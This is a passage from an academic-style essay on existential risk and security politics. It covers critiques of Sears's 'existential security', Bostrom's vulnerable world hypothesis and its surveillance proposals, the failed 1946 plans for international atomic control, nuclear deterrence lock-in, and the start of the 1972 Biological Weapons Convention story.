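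Ord also uses the phrase "existential security", but he means a condition in which existential risk stays negligible, while Sears means a way of making policy. A government could follow Sears's advice and the world might still never reach Ord's condition.

### Hobson and Corry's reply

Hobson and Corry credited Sears with bringing an explicit theory of security to a field that had mostly treated security as an obvious good. The appreciation *Nathan Sears* describes his aim as rethinking international relations "almost from the ground up". Hobson and Corry doubted that he had gone deep enough, because they thought he had kept the old way of thinking about security and enlarged what it protects.

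Existential-risk writers first identified humanity as what is threatened. Lewis-Jones, who adopts Sears's framework, says that it recognises humanity as a single group worthy of collective survival. Hobson and Corry reply that people create such a group by defining it, and that they have often defined it badly. Europeans, for example, used to class some peoples with nature, as "savages", and so denied them the protection due to humans. Writers today are more likely to include everyone, but this invites the charge of hiding inequality, because treating humanity as one vulnerable species groups the people who produce a danger with those most exposed to it. Including future people adds an unknown number of members who cannot speak for themselves.

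This objection is much stronger against policies than against the idea of extinction. A virus could infect all eight billion people however anyone defines humanity. But when someone says "humanity must give up this technology", particular people will have to give it up, and the word "humanity" does not identify them.

Hobson and Corry's second worry was the blurred line between risks and threats. An army can stand down when the enemy withdraws, but the possibility that somebody will misuse a DNA synthesizer never goes away, so a policy that treats it as an emergency has no obvious end. They feared this could lead to "total risk-security", in which officials find something to guard against in almost every part of life.

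Sears held that the logic of security, protecting something from threats to its survival, stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry drew on Wæver to argue that security is a practice with a history. From around 1940, ministries of war gave way to institutions of national security, above all in the United States, and these institutions came to work in terms of "us and them", national sovereignty and exceptional measures. If they took charge of protecting the species, they would probably bring these habits with them. Somebody would also have to decide for the planet, as a sovereign does for a state, who needs protection, from what and by which means. Hobson and Corry recalled Schmitt's suspicion of people who speak for humanity. They asked whether existential security might legitimate "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and predicted that at worst its practitioners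 would be a global security elite working within the existing hierarchy of states.

Hobson and Corry considered the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's suggestion that a shared awareness of humanity's situation might come before politics and unite people against common dangers. They thought this might be desirable, but argued that the world consists of many unequal societies, so every account of the common interest is given from a particular position among them.

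That last point is true but proves less than it appears to. If every universal claim carries somebody's interests, we can't reject a particular claim just because it does. The campaign against smallpox came from somewhere in particular too. Hobson and Corry also offered no case in which a government used the prevention of extinction as cover for domination. The "bad track record" they cite is one of violence in the name of civilisation and humanity in general. They identified a way existential security could go wrong, and they ended by asking how security might change rather than telling people to abandon the project. Their most useful question to Sears was whether national security is really obsolete, "or do we only wish it to be so".

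### Who defines the risks, and who creates them

In 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, criticised what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they regard as the field's most influential tradition. They warned that its moral and empirical assumptions might be especially "vulnerable to securitisation and misuse".

The techno-utopian approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring forms of life beyond the human one. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it. Strong longtermists hold that in some decisions the effects on the distant future matter most. Few writers accept all three, and Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model to compare real authors against.

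The combination is powerful because the numbers are so large. A low estimate that they cite is 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than are alive today. Bostrom has suggested that wider settlement of space could allow as many as 10^58 happy simulated lives. Someone who accepts such calculations, with no other moral rule to limit them, can justify almost any sacrifice by people living now.

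Cremer and Kemp argue that most people do not share these beliefs. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Most existential-risk research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the wider public would put a billion years of sustainable and equal life, without major technological progress, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

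They are probably right about that example, but the evidence is thin. A 2007 survey of transhumanists shows who joined an association, but nobody knows how many other people would accept some transhumanist ideas. Studies of public views on extinction find some overlap with the views of the field's experts, depending on how researchers word the questions. Cremer and Kemp also acknowledge that an unpopular moral view may still be correct. A vote among the living would also leave out future generations, who have a large stake in the result.

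Their remedy is to study what could kill great numbers of people separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society, and to let a wider public deliberate about policy. This doesn't require anyone to settle which morality is right. A physicist can estimate how much soot a burning city produces without deciding whether humans ought to colonize other galaxies. This approach would bring the subject closer to Sears's narrower definition.

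Kemp also asks who creates the risks, and in whose interest. In a chapter with Cremer, he complains that the techno-utopian approach suits elites who are contributing to existential risk. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, some while warning that it could end humanity. Yet writers on existential risk tend to present "humanity" as both victim and culprit, a species that invents things it can't control. Who creates a danger affects how to reduce it. If everybody does, it may make sense to watch everybody, but if a few ministries and laboratories do, it makes more sense to restrain them.

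### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The argument in the literature that most alarms these critics is about surveillance of everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

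Nuclear weapons are a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. He thinks we were lucky that physics does not allow this, and that we have no assurance the next invention will be as hard to misuse.

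The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
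- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By "devastation" he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Today, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. Their deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but not extinction, and not necessarily an existential catastrophe of any kind. He chose this threshold deliberately, arguing that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on a far smaller scale. The argument for extraordinary measures can therefore apply to disasters that most people, and perhaps some whole countries, would survive.

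A weapon that anyone can use is one kind of black ball. Another would give states a strong reason to strike first, for example by making it easy to find the submarines that carry an enemy's missiles. A third could work like a much worse version of climate change, in which billions of people each do a little damage for a small private gain. A technology might also carry a hidden danger that nobody notices until it is too late.

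Bostrom considers several ways to reduce the danger before he turns to surveillance. He favours slowing down particularly dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thinks stopping technology altogether is unrealistic and would do so much harm that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. This argument depends on how he defines the term. If permanent stagnation counts as a catastrophe comparable to the one it would prevent, then a general halt is no solution, even though some people would surely prefer it to cameras in their homes. He also doubts that making people kinder would help much against weapons that individuals can use. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since one of them may be enough to cause the destruction.

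That leaves policing and global government. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Computers analyse the recordings live and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how else governments could use the system. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also discusses locking people up before they can act, and expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

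Surveillance at home does little about dangers that come from governments themselves. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people very effectively, so stronger policing might even make war worse. For these dangers he looks to a global authority that could dismantle all nuclear weapons and inspect every country, or perhaps keep an arsenal of its own. It would also have to deal with countries that refused to watch their citizens. He says that if a single release of a virus could kill billions, a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", like a failed state that shelters pirates.

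### What Bostrom recommends, and who would rule

Hobson and Corry are unfair to Bostrom when they treat this article as the clearest sign of where an "uncritical embrace" of security thinking leads. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether mass surveillance or world government would be good overall, and claims only that the hypothesis gives an additional reason for them, to weigh against the reasons on the other side. His immediate proposals are much milder: better tracking of dangerous materials, background checks for staff in some laboratories, having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, and a stronger ban on biological weapons.

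He also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that a majority could use it to crush unpopular ways of life. He adds that if a special interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Ord would call that an existential catastrophe.

The critics have a better case about how the argument could be used. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing against surveillance and world government, because he takes the objections to be well known. His point about timing makes early action look prudent. If a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow, a government might have only days or hours to respond, far too little time to build a worldwide surveillance system, so it would need to have one on standby. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism",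 and suggests reducing the danger by requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can activate the system. An interior minister who already wants the cameras can quote Bostrom's reason for building them and omit both the danger and the safeguard.

Power in such a world would belong to whoever ran the system. Bostrom says his hypothesis requires only that one superpower become dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency, and that the methods need not be fully legitimate. He doesn't call this attractive, but it closely fits Hobson and Corry's description, since one state would be acting for humanity in an emergency it had itself declared.

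Bostrom's standard for policing also bears on Kemp's question. He wants the police to be able to suppress activities that a very large majority of people strongly condemn, and he adds in brackets that a majority weighted by power should condemn them too. The condition would prevent officials from using the system against merely unusual behaviour. It would also let a dangerous activity continue if enough powerful people wanted it to.

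The forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* disputes earlier steps in the argument. It points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep developing regardless. Bostrom replies to the first point that a few people may be enough. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to use a weapon that could cause such a catastrophe and impossible to deter. That would be over 8,200 people worldwide, but he cites no study for the figure, and nobody has yet found a weapon that would test it. A rough estimate of their number would help in judging whether everybody should have to wear a camera because of them.

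### Extinction spares nobody

Defenders of existential-risk work argue that it could not secretly serve a special interest, because extinction would kill rulers, generals and shareholders along with everyone else. Preventing unemployment or crime can help some people at the expense of others, but survival seems to be an aim that people share regardless of their power or status.

The reply is largely right about extinction itself. Some people want to destroy the world or would accept the end of humans if worthy successors replaced them, but hardly any government or company plans to profit from human extinction. Those who doubt that a warning is sincere therefore need to explain why the speaker would ignore a danger to himself. The reply does not extend to every measure against extinction, because people who sell surveillance cameras can want both to survive and to sell cameras.

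It is weaker when the question is how much risk to accept. Suppose a new weapon adds 0.1 per cent to the chance of human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 8.2 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). The state that wants the weapon has 340 million citizens, so its share is 340,000. If the state counts only its own citizens, it will accept the risk for any benefit worth more than 340,000 of their lives.

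If the government values the weapon at a million of its citizens' lives, it calculates a net gain of 660,000 lives after subtracting the 340,000 expected deaths among them. The other 7.86 million expected deaths fall on foreigners, who get nothing in return. A government can reach this conclusion without malice, just by looking after its own citizens, as governments usually promise to do. If ten states reason the same way and each adds a separate risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is about 1 per cent.

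The example assumes that people know the probability and can weigh the benefits against lives, but they usually can't do either. It also leaves out future people. Including 10^16 of them would raise the expected loss to about ten trillion lives, and even a benefit shared by everyone alive would then look far too small to justify the risk. The acceptable level of risk therefore depends on whom the decision-maker counts, and the fact that people share the danger doesn't settle who should be counted.

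In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of killing everything on Earth, and that only ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not wait. They might have gone ahead so that Germany would not be the only country with the bomb.

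Stopping Hitler was much more than a selfish national aim, so the choice would have been hard. But people in India and Brazil would have faced the same 1 per cent chance of death as Americans without anyone asking them, and they could not have checked the number. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that decisions must rest on "our best current subjective estimate" of a risk, but in 1945 only a small group of scientists, working in secret for one side in a war, could make that estimate.

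The reply is weakest for lost potential, since everyone alive could live well in a world that had permanently lost its potential. Some people might even benefit, such as the rulers of a permanent world tyranny. A government or company that expected to lead the settlement of space could also gain if people equated its plans with humanity's potential, because anyone who opposed them would then seem to endanger humanity. A fishing village has as much reason as anyone to prevent extinction, but its people may not want their descendants to become posthuman or settle other planets, and they might reasonably refuse to wear a camera to make that possible for other people's descendants.

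## The plan for international control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1946

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, then the only ones in the world, and to put the dangerous parts of every country's atomic industry under an international authority. The Soviet Union answered with a plan under which the Americans would destroy their bombs first. Both governments said they were protecting humanity. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

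### The scientists' appeals

The idea of world control came from people building the bomb. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised the American project after escaping from occupied Denmark, expected an arms race unless Britain and the United States told the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. He made this case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the work secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

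In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned the American government that its lead in atomic weapons would last only a few years, since physicists everywhere knew the basic science. They added that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would make it harder to persuade other countries that Americans wanted to abolish these weapons. Two months later American planes dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

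After the bombings, scientists founded organisations and lobbied Congress, and Albert Einstein called for a world government. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with atomic weapons, cites Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the years from 1944 to 1951 were exceptional. The bomb's spectacular effect and the sense of crisis led powerful people to consider proposals they would normally have dismissed as naive. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to plan the control of atomic energy and the elimination of atomic weapons.

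By then the Soviet Union was already trying to build a bomb as fast as possible. Stalin had created a special committee for this under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He saw the attack on Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and let the United States dictate the peace. He was partly right about the motive. Truman had a different main reason for using the bomb, but he also expected it to help him deal with Stalin.

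### What Baruch changed

Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, led a committee to prepare a policy for the UN talks. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, led its expert advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, which the government published in March 1946, started from a technical problem. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If each state ran its own reactors and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to catch small thefts in plants that the operators knew much better than they did.

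The advisers therefore wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. States could keep safer activities, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. This would make inspection easier, because any government that mined uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to prove what it meant to do with the metal. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries. If a state seized the plants on its soil, it would reveal its intentions, and the others would have time to respond with plants of their own.

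Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him "quite sick". On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" ("quick" is an old word for "living"). If it failed, he said, "we have damned every man to be the slave of fear". Lewis-Jones uses this passage as the motto of his article.

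Baruch kept the international authority but added fixed punishments for states that broke the rules, which no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape. He thought people had heard enough pious promises and wanted enforceable sanctions. Acheson considered the addition useless and harmful. He thought that only war could stop a great power that broke the treaty, whatever the voting rules were, and that the demand would almost certainly make the Russians refuse the plan.

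Baruch also insisted that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls and punishments were working. The earlier plan from Acheson's committee, which people remember as generous, also included a delay that protected the American lead for a time. In the letter accompanying its report, the committee pointed out that the dangerous plants would remain in the United States during the transition, so the country would be well placed if the plan broke down.

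Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and treat any violation as "a most serious crime against humanity".

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mines and plants | An international authority owns and runs them | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
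| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, with no date | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checks | The authority's own staff in the plants, and some inspection | The same, with inspectors free to enter every country | No international inspectors at first |
| Punishment | Other states respond once they have a warning | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders at home, and the veto stays |

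Neither side moved far in the following months. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. That summer Congress stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain secretly decided in January 1947 to make its own. On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the talks petered out over the next two years.

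### What each side stood to lose

If both sides had signed Baruch's plan and kept to it, the United States would have lost a monopoly that was going to end anyway, but it would still have had the only scientists and engineers who had built a bomb. The Soviet Union would have saved a great deal of money and no longer had to fear American bombs. But it would have had to let foreigners into a closed country and depend for atomic power on an authority in which countries friendly to the United States had a majority, and Stalin could infer from the vote of ten to none how that authority might decide.

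The two plans differed most in who would bear the risk if they broke down halfway, because each government proposed an order of steps that left that risk to the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would by then have shown foreigners its uranium deposits and given up its own project, while the Americans still had their bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs, while Soviet scientists could have carried on in secret.

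Historians have read the American offer as sincere, as a cover for monopoly, and as both. One argument for sincerity is that a government that only wanted to keep its monopoly had no need to publish a detailed plan for ending it. The scientists behind the plan had also pressed for international control before there was a bomb to protect, and Bohr had damaged his standing with Churchill by doing so. Truman told Congress in October 1945 that the hope of civilisation lay in international arrangements to renounce the bomb altogether, if possible.

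He also called American possession of the bomb "a sacred trust" later that month, which is close to what Carr meant by a state that treats its own interest as everybody's. Since 1944 the United States and Britain had been quietly buying up the world's uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. A state also risks little by making an offer it expects the other side to reject. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports one recent conclusion that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement the American position.

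A mixed reading of American motives fits best. American leaders seem to have been ready to give up the bomb if they could be certain that nobody else would build one, but they asked the Soviet Union to accept uncertainty in the meantime. This partly supports the charge that appeals to humanity's security disguised national interests. The best test would have been whether the United States gave up its weapons when the time came, but Stalin refused the plan, so it never had to choose.

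Stalin would probably have refused any plan that let inspectors into his country, so his refusal is not good evidence of American bad faith either. He told a British journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. On 25 December, five days before the vote in New York, his physicists started their first reactor in Moscow. The Soviet proposal also fits the view that appeals to humanity disguise particular interests, because a ban in humanity's name would have disarmed only the United States, the one state that had atomic bombs.

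People outside both governments had more reason to complain that "humanity" did not include them. In February 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, to leave so that the navy could test atomic bombs there. He told them it was "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". The first test took place on 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech. Islanders who went back in the 1970s had to leave again because of radiation. The miners who dug the uranium in the Congo had no seat on the commission that debated who should own it.

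The case offers less support for the claim that appeals to humanity bring in secrecy and emergency powers. The secrecy began with the wartime project, before the appeals, and the scientists who appealed to humanity wanted less of it. Congress tightened the secrecy rules to protect an American advantage.

### Sears's explanation

Sears made the failure of 1946 one of three cases in his doctoral dissertation, alongside artificial intelligence and the ban on biological weapons. He wanted to know why the great powers accept that some dangers, but not others, threaten everyone and require extraordinary action. *Nathan Sears*, an appreciation by his colleague Haydn Belfield, lists biological weapons, nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons among the dangers on which Sears thought the powers had agreed. The failures include atomic energy in 1946, climate change and the prohibition of nuclear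 weapons.

Sears called the failures "macrosecuritisation failure". No world government can speak and act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, and two framings of the danger compete for their leaders' support. In the humanity framing, the danger threatens everyone and the remedy is common restraint, while in the national framing the danger is that a rival will get ahead. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on AI policy that adopts his theory, associates the national framing with military force and deterrence. Sears argued that when the national framing prevails, leaders fear the rival more than they fear the danger to humanity.

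He used three variables to explain which framing prevails:

- **The stability of the balance of power.** Leaders who expect a rival to overtake them have more to fear from restraint.
- **Domestic actors.** Scientists, soldiers, officials and politicians compete to convince whoever has the power to decide, and some are much better placed than others.
- **Leaders' beliefs.** A president who thinks a weapon could end civilisation may accept risks that he would refuse for an ordinary weapon.

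Three conditions worked against agreement in 1946. Germany and Japan had just collapsed, Britain was losing its place among the great powers, and the United States had a monopoly of unknown length. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the monopoly might last twenty years, while many scientists thought about five. Because it was expected to end, the United States had a reason to use its advantage while it lasted, and the Soviet Union had a reason to build its own bomb quickly.

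The American scientists had public sympathy at home, but Baruch represented the United States in the negotiations. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets helped those who argued against sharing them. Soviet scientists could not campaign. Truman was half convinced that the bomb threatened civilisation, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

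This is a good description of the failure, but the case cannot show which variable mattered most, because all of them worked against an agreement. Stalin's attitude alone may have been enough to prevent one. If so, a stronger scientists' movement in America or a more convinced president would have changed the wording of the offer but not the result.

Baruch opened his speech with the humanity framing and ended with terms that served the national one, so a reader could classify it either way. If we infer from the plan's failure that the national framing prevailed, we can't then use that framing to explain the failure, because the argument would be circular. We would need evidence from before the outcome, such as what officials said to each other in private while the terms could still change. Truman's remark about the gun is evidence of this kind, although he made it after Baruch had presented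 the plan.

The theory has more trouble explaining why the United States made the offer at all. An unstable balance of power should have favoured the national framing from the start, yet at one of the least stable moments of the century, a state with a nuclear monopoly proposed the most ambitious disarmament plan that any nuclear power has put forward. Zaidi and Dafoe offer a plausible explanation, that the shock of the bomb briefly made people willing to consider anything, but Sears's theory does not include shock as a variable.

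Belfield would have challenged Sears with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which Belfield considers an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Sears's first variable can explain the timing, since by then each side had an arsenal that the other could not destroy, and the balance was much steadier than in 1946. It's less clear that framing the danger as a threat to humanity had anything to do with the agreement. The treaty kept each country open to attack so that both would be deterred, and a general on either side could support it without considering the rest of the world.

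Because the theory focuses on the great powers, it also largely leaves out the people of Bikini. Sears was aware of the problem. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield reports, he faulted his own work for "papering-over difference" to create a single humanity, and he asked who defines humanity and for what ends.

### How the bomb became permanent

Governments understood the danger better after 1946 and could have returned to the idea of international control. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, gives two reasons why they did not.

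In 1946 people did not agree that the bomb threatened humanity's survival, or that it required extraordinary measures. They had reason to doubt it, because the United States had only about nine bombs, each able to destroy a city centre, and Europe had just survived the destruction of dozens of cities by ordinary bombing. Bohr and Einstein were asking governments to act on a forecast, since the first test of a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times more powerful, came in 1952, and research on nuclear winter in the 1980s.

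By the time the forecast came true, states had built armies around the weapon, and allies and whole industries depended on it. This pattern is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but learns its effects only after change has become difficult. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, has a similar theory about technology treaties in general. Uncertainty and unequal capabilities block a strong agreement at first, and by the time both problems ease, the technology is entrenched.

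The article's other reason is that people who live under deterrence receive most of its benefits, while others suffer much of the harm. If nuclear weapons do make major war less frequent, as defenders of deterrence believe, the benefit comes every year, but the war is far worse when deterrence eventually fails. Rendall had earlier called deterrence a "front-loaded good" for this reason in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022).

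If deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term and about 63 per cent over a century. The president may think 4 per cent an acceptable risk for preventing a conventional war that seems much more likely. Each successor will face the same 4 per cent and can reason in the same way until deterrence fails, without any ill intent or error in arithmetic.

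Some of the harm also falls on other countries and other species. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* therefore describes deterrence as possibly a good gamble for the people alive in a nuclear state but a bad one for all generations together. This extends the hidden-inequality version of the charge to differences between generations. A statesman who says that the bomb keeps "us" safe may be right about the people who can vote for him without being right about people in other countries or later generations.

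Voters do not seem to make this calculation deliberately. In surveys from the Cold War and since, many Americans and Russians thought that a nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but few named it as one of their country's most important problems. Researchers in the 1980s found that people saw nuclear war as a distant prospect they could do nothing about, and unemployment and inflation as present problems. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find a related habit among policymakers who think in terms of states, who treat such dangers as lasting conditions to be managed, whereas appeals to humanity's survival assume that humanity's time may run out.

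Lock-in is not absolute, since South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them all by the early 1990s, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union. But none of these governments gave up a long-established deterrent against a nuclear rival. Deudney (2024), who thinks a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct, stresses how few great powers shaped the response to the new weapon, and none of those powers has disarmed.

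The argument is weaker on whether deterrence does more good than harm. It depends on a fairly confident judgement that deterrence will eventually fail, and that the resulting war would be worse than all the wars deterrence had prevented. If the yearly chance of failure could be steadily reduced, the total chance of failure over all time might stay well below certainty. A defender of deterrence would have to explain how to keep reducing it through every crisis and change of government.

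### Realists after the bomb

Other thinkers shared Morgenthau and Niebuhr's conclusion that the bomb had made self-help self-defeating. Lewis-Jones draws on van Munster and Sylvest, who group the realist John Herz with Bertrand Russell, Günther Anders and Lewis Mumford as "nuclear realists". All four were concerned with the survival of the species and thought real security required going beyond national security.

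Herz, a German-born American political scientist, argued in the 1950s that states had won people's loyalty because they could protect them. Fortresses and armies formed a hard shell around a state, and an enemy had to break it to reach the people inside. Bombers weakened the shell, and nuclear weapons made it useless, since an enemy could destroy the whole population without defeating the army. A government with nuclear weapons can threaten revenge, but its survival and its people's depend on the rival always being safe and calm enough to decide not to attack.

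Herz had also described the trap the two governments faced in 1946, which he called the security dilemma. A state arms itself because it cannot be sure of its neighbour's intentions, and the neighbour takes this as a threat and arms as well. Both end up less safe, even if neither wants a war.

Morgenthau's case for world government rested on similar reasoning. In 1961 he complained that people still thought of nuclear death as "only a quantitative extension" of the mass killing of earlier wars, when in his view it changed the meaning of human existence. He did not expect a world state soon, because it would need the support of a world community, which did not exist. He had changed his mind about what survival requires, but he was as doubtful as before that states would do it.

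Anders, a German philosopher, was more interested in the imagination than in states. He argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot picture or feel. Someone can grieve for one dead child and perhaps for ten, but hardly anyone's grief grows in proportion when the number is a million. If he was right, better information about nuclear war would not be enough to change policy. This fits the surveys in which people expect nuclear war to kill them but worry about prices.

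In 1946 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell supported international control and argued that if the Soviet Union would not accept it, the West should apply pressure, even at the risk of war. He reasoned that a war while only one side had the bomb would be less terrible than a later one in which both sides had it. His appeal to humanity was sincere, but it made the Soviet Union an enemy standing in humanity's way, as Schmitt had predicted such appeals would do. Russell changed his position after the Soviet Union had its own weapons, and in 1955 he and Einstein issued a manifesto that addressed both sides as members of a species whose survival was in doubt.

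### Whether states must want it for themselves

Lewis-Jones concludes from the realists' argument that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. He accepts much of the dependence version of the charge, which holds that only states can carry out such a plan, but he treats that dependence as a condition to satisfy.

In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union yet faced destruction if deterrence failed. Truman could reasonably believe that nine bombs made his country safer, and Stalin could reasonably believe that having nine of his own would make his country safer too. The argument that national survival depends on everyone's survival became true for them only later, when each side had thousands of warheads, and by then both governments were used to living with the weapons.

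Lewis-Jones explains states' continued inaction by "ontological security", a state's wish to remain the kind of state it believes itself to be. Governments that have thought of themselves as nuclear powers for decades may resist disarmament even when it would make them safer. This might help explain the behaviour of France or Russia today, but it can't explain much about 1946, when the United States had had the bomb for less than a year and the Soviet Union had none. Ordinary mistrust was enough to prevent agreement then.

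Lewis-Jones takes a harder line in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*. He thinks the case for humanity has to "overwhelm" deterrence and replace the whole system, because supporters of deterrence also present it as a matter of survival. He doubts that making nuclear weapons less respectable, a main purpose of the 2017 treaty banning them, is enough. His example of a state already acting for humanity's survival is Mexico, which led the effort for a 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. However, Mexico had no nuclear weapons to give up and had good reason to keep other states' weapons out of its region. The example therefore supports his view that such measures work when they also serve the state, but it does not show how to persuade a state that has nuclear weapons of its own.

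His two positions are in tension. If states will protect humanity only for reasons of national security, an argument that sets humanity above national security will probably not convince them. One could reconcile the two by saying that the meaning of national security must change before the old system can end, but someone would have to act first, and the negotiators of 1946 could not agree on who.

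Lewis-Jones wants scholars to give more attention to a new plan for global nuclear control, though he thinks its chances are marginal while the great powers are rivals. The plan might require a body above states to take charge of all thermonuclear weapons, and he suggests that this body would probably be the UN Security Council. The council's five permanent members are the same states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and each still has the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

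## The ban on biological weapons, agreed in everyone's name and useful to the strongest states

Twenty-six years after the first proposals for atomic control, the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to give up a weapon that could kill on a huge scale. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. In its preamble, the members declare that they are acting "for the sake of all mankind". Both superpowers also had their own reasons for signing, and neither had to admit inspectors.

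### Separating germs from gas

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states promised not to use poison gas or germs in war. They could still make and store both, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In August 1968 Britain proposed a new treaty on biological weapons alone. Armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and several would not give it up without strict inspection, but few had serious plans for germs. Britain had ended its own work on offensive biological weapons in the 1950s and had nuclear weapons, so it risked little by proposing a ban.

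The Soviet Union, its allies, Sweden and many non-aligned countries wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. They feared that a ban on biological weapons alone would make chemical weapons look acceptable and weaken the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which covered both. They also had reason to ask whether separating the two suited the United States, which had never ratified the Protocol and was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with the United States against, that the Protocol prohibited the use of such chemicals in war.

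A few weeks earlier, on 25 November, President Richard Nixon had announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological warfare, get rid of its stocks and confine its research to defence. He warned that these weapons could cause global epidemics, and said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

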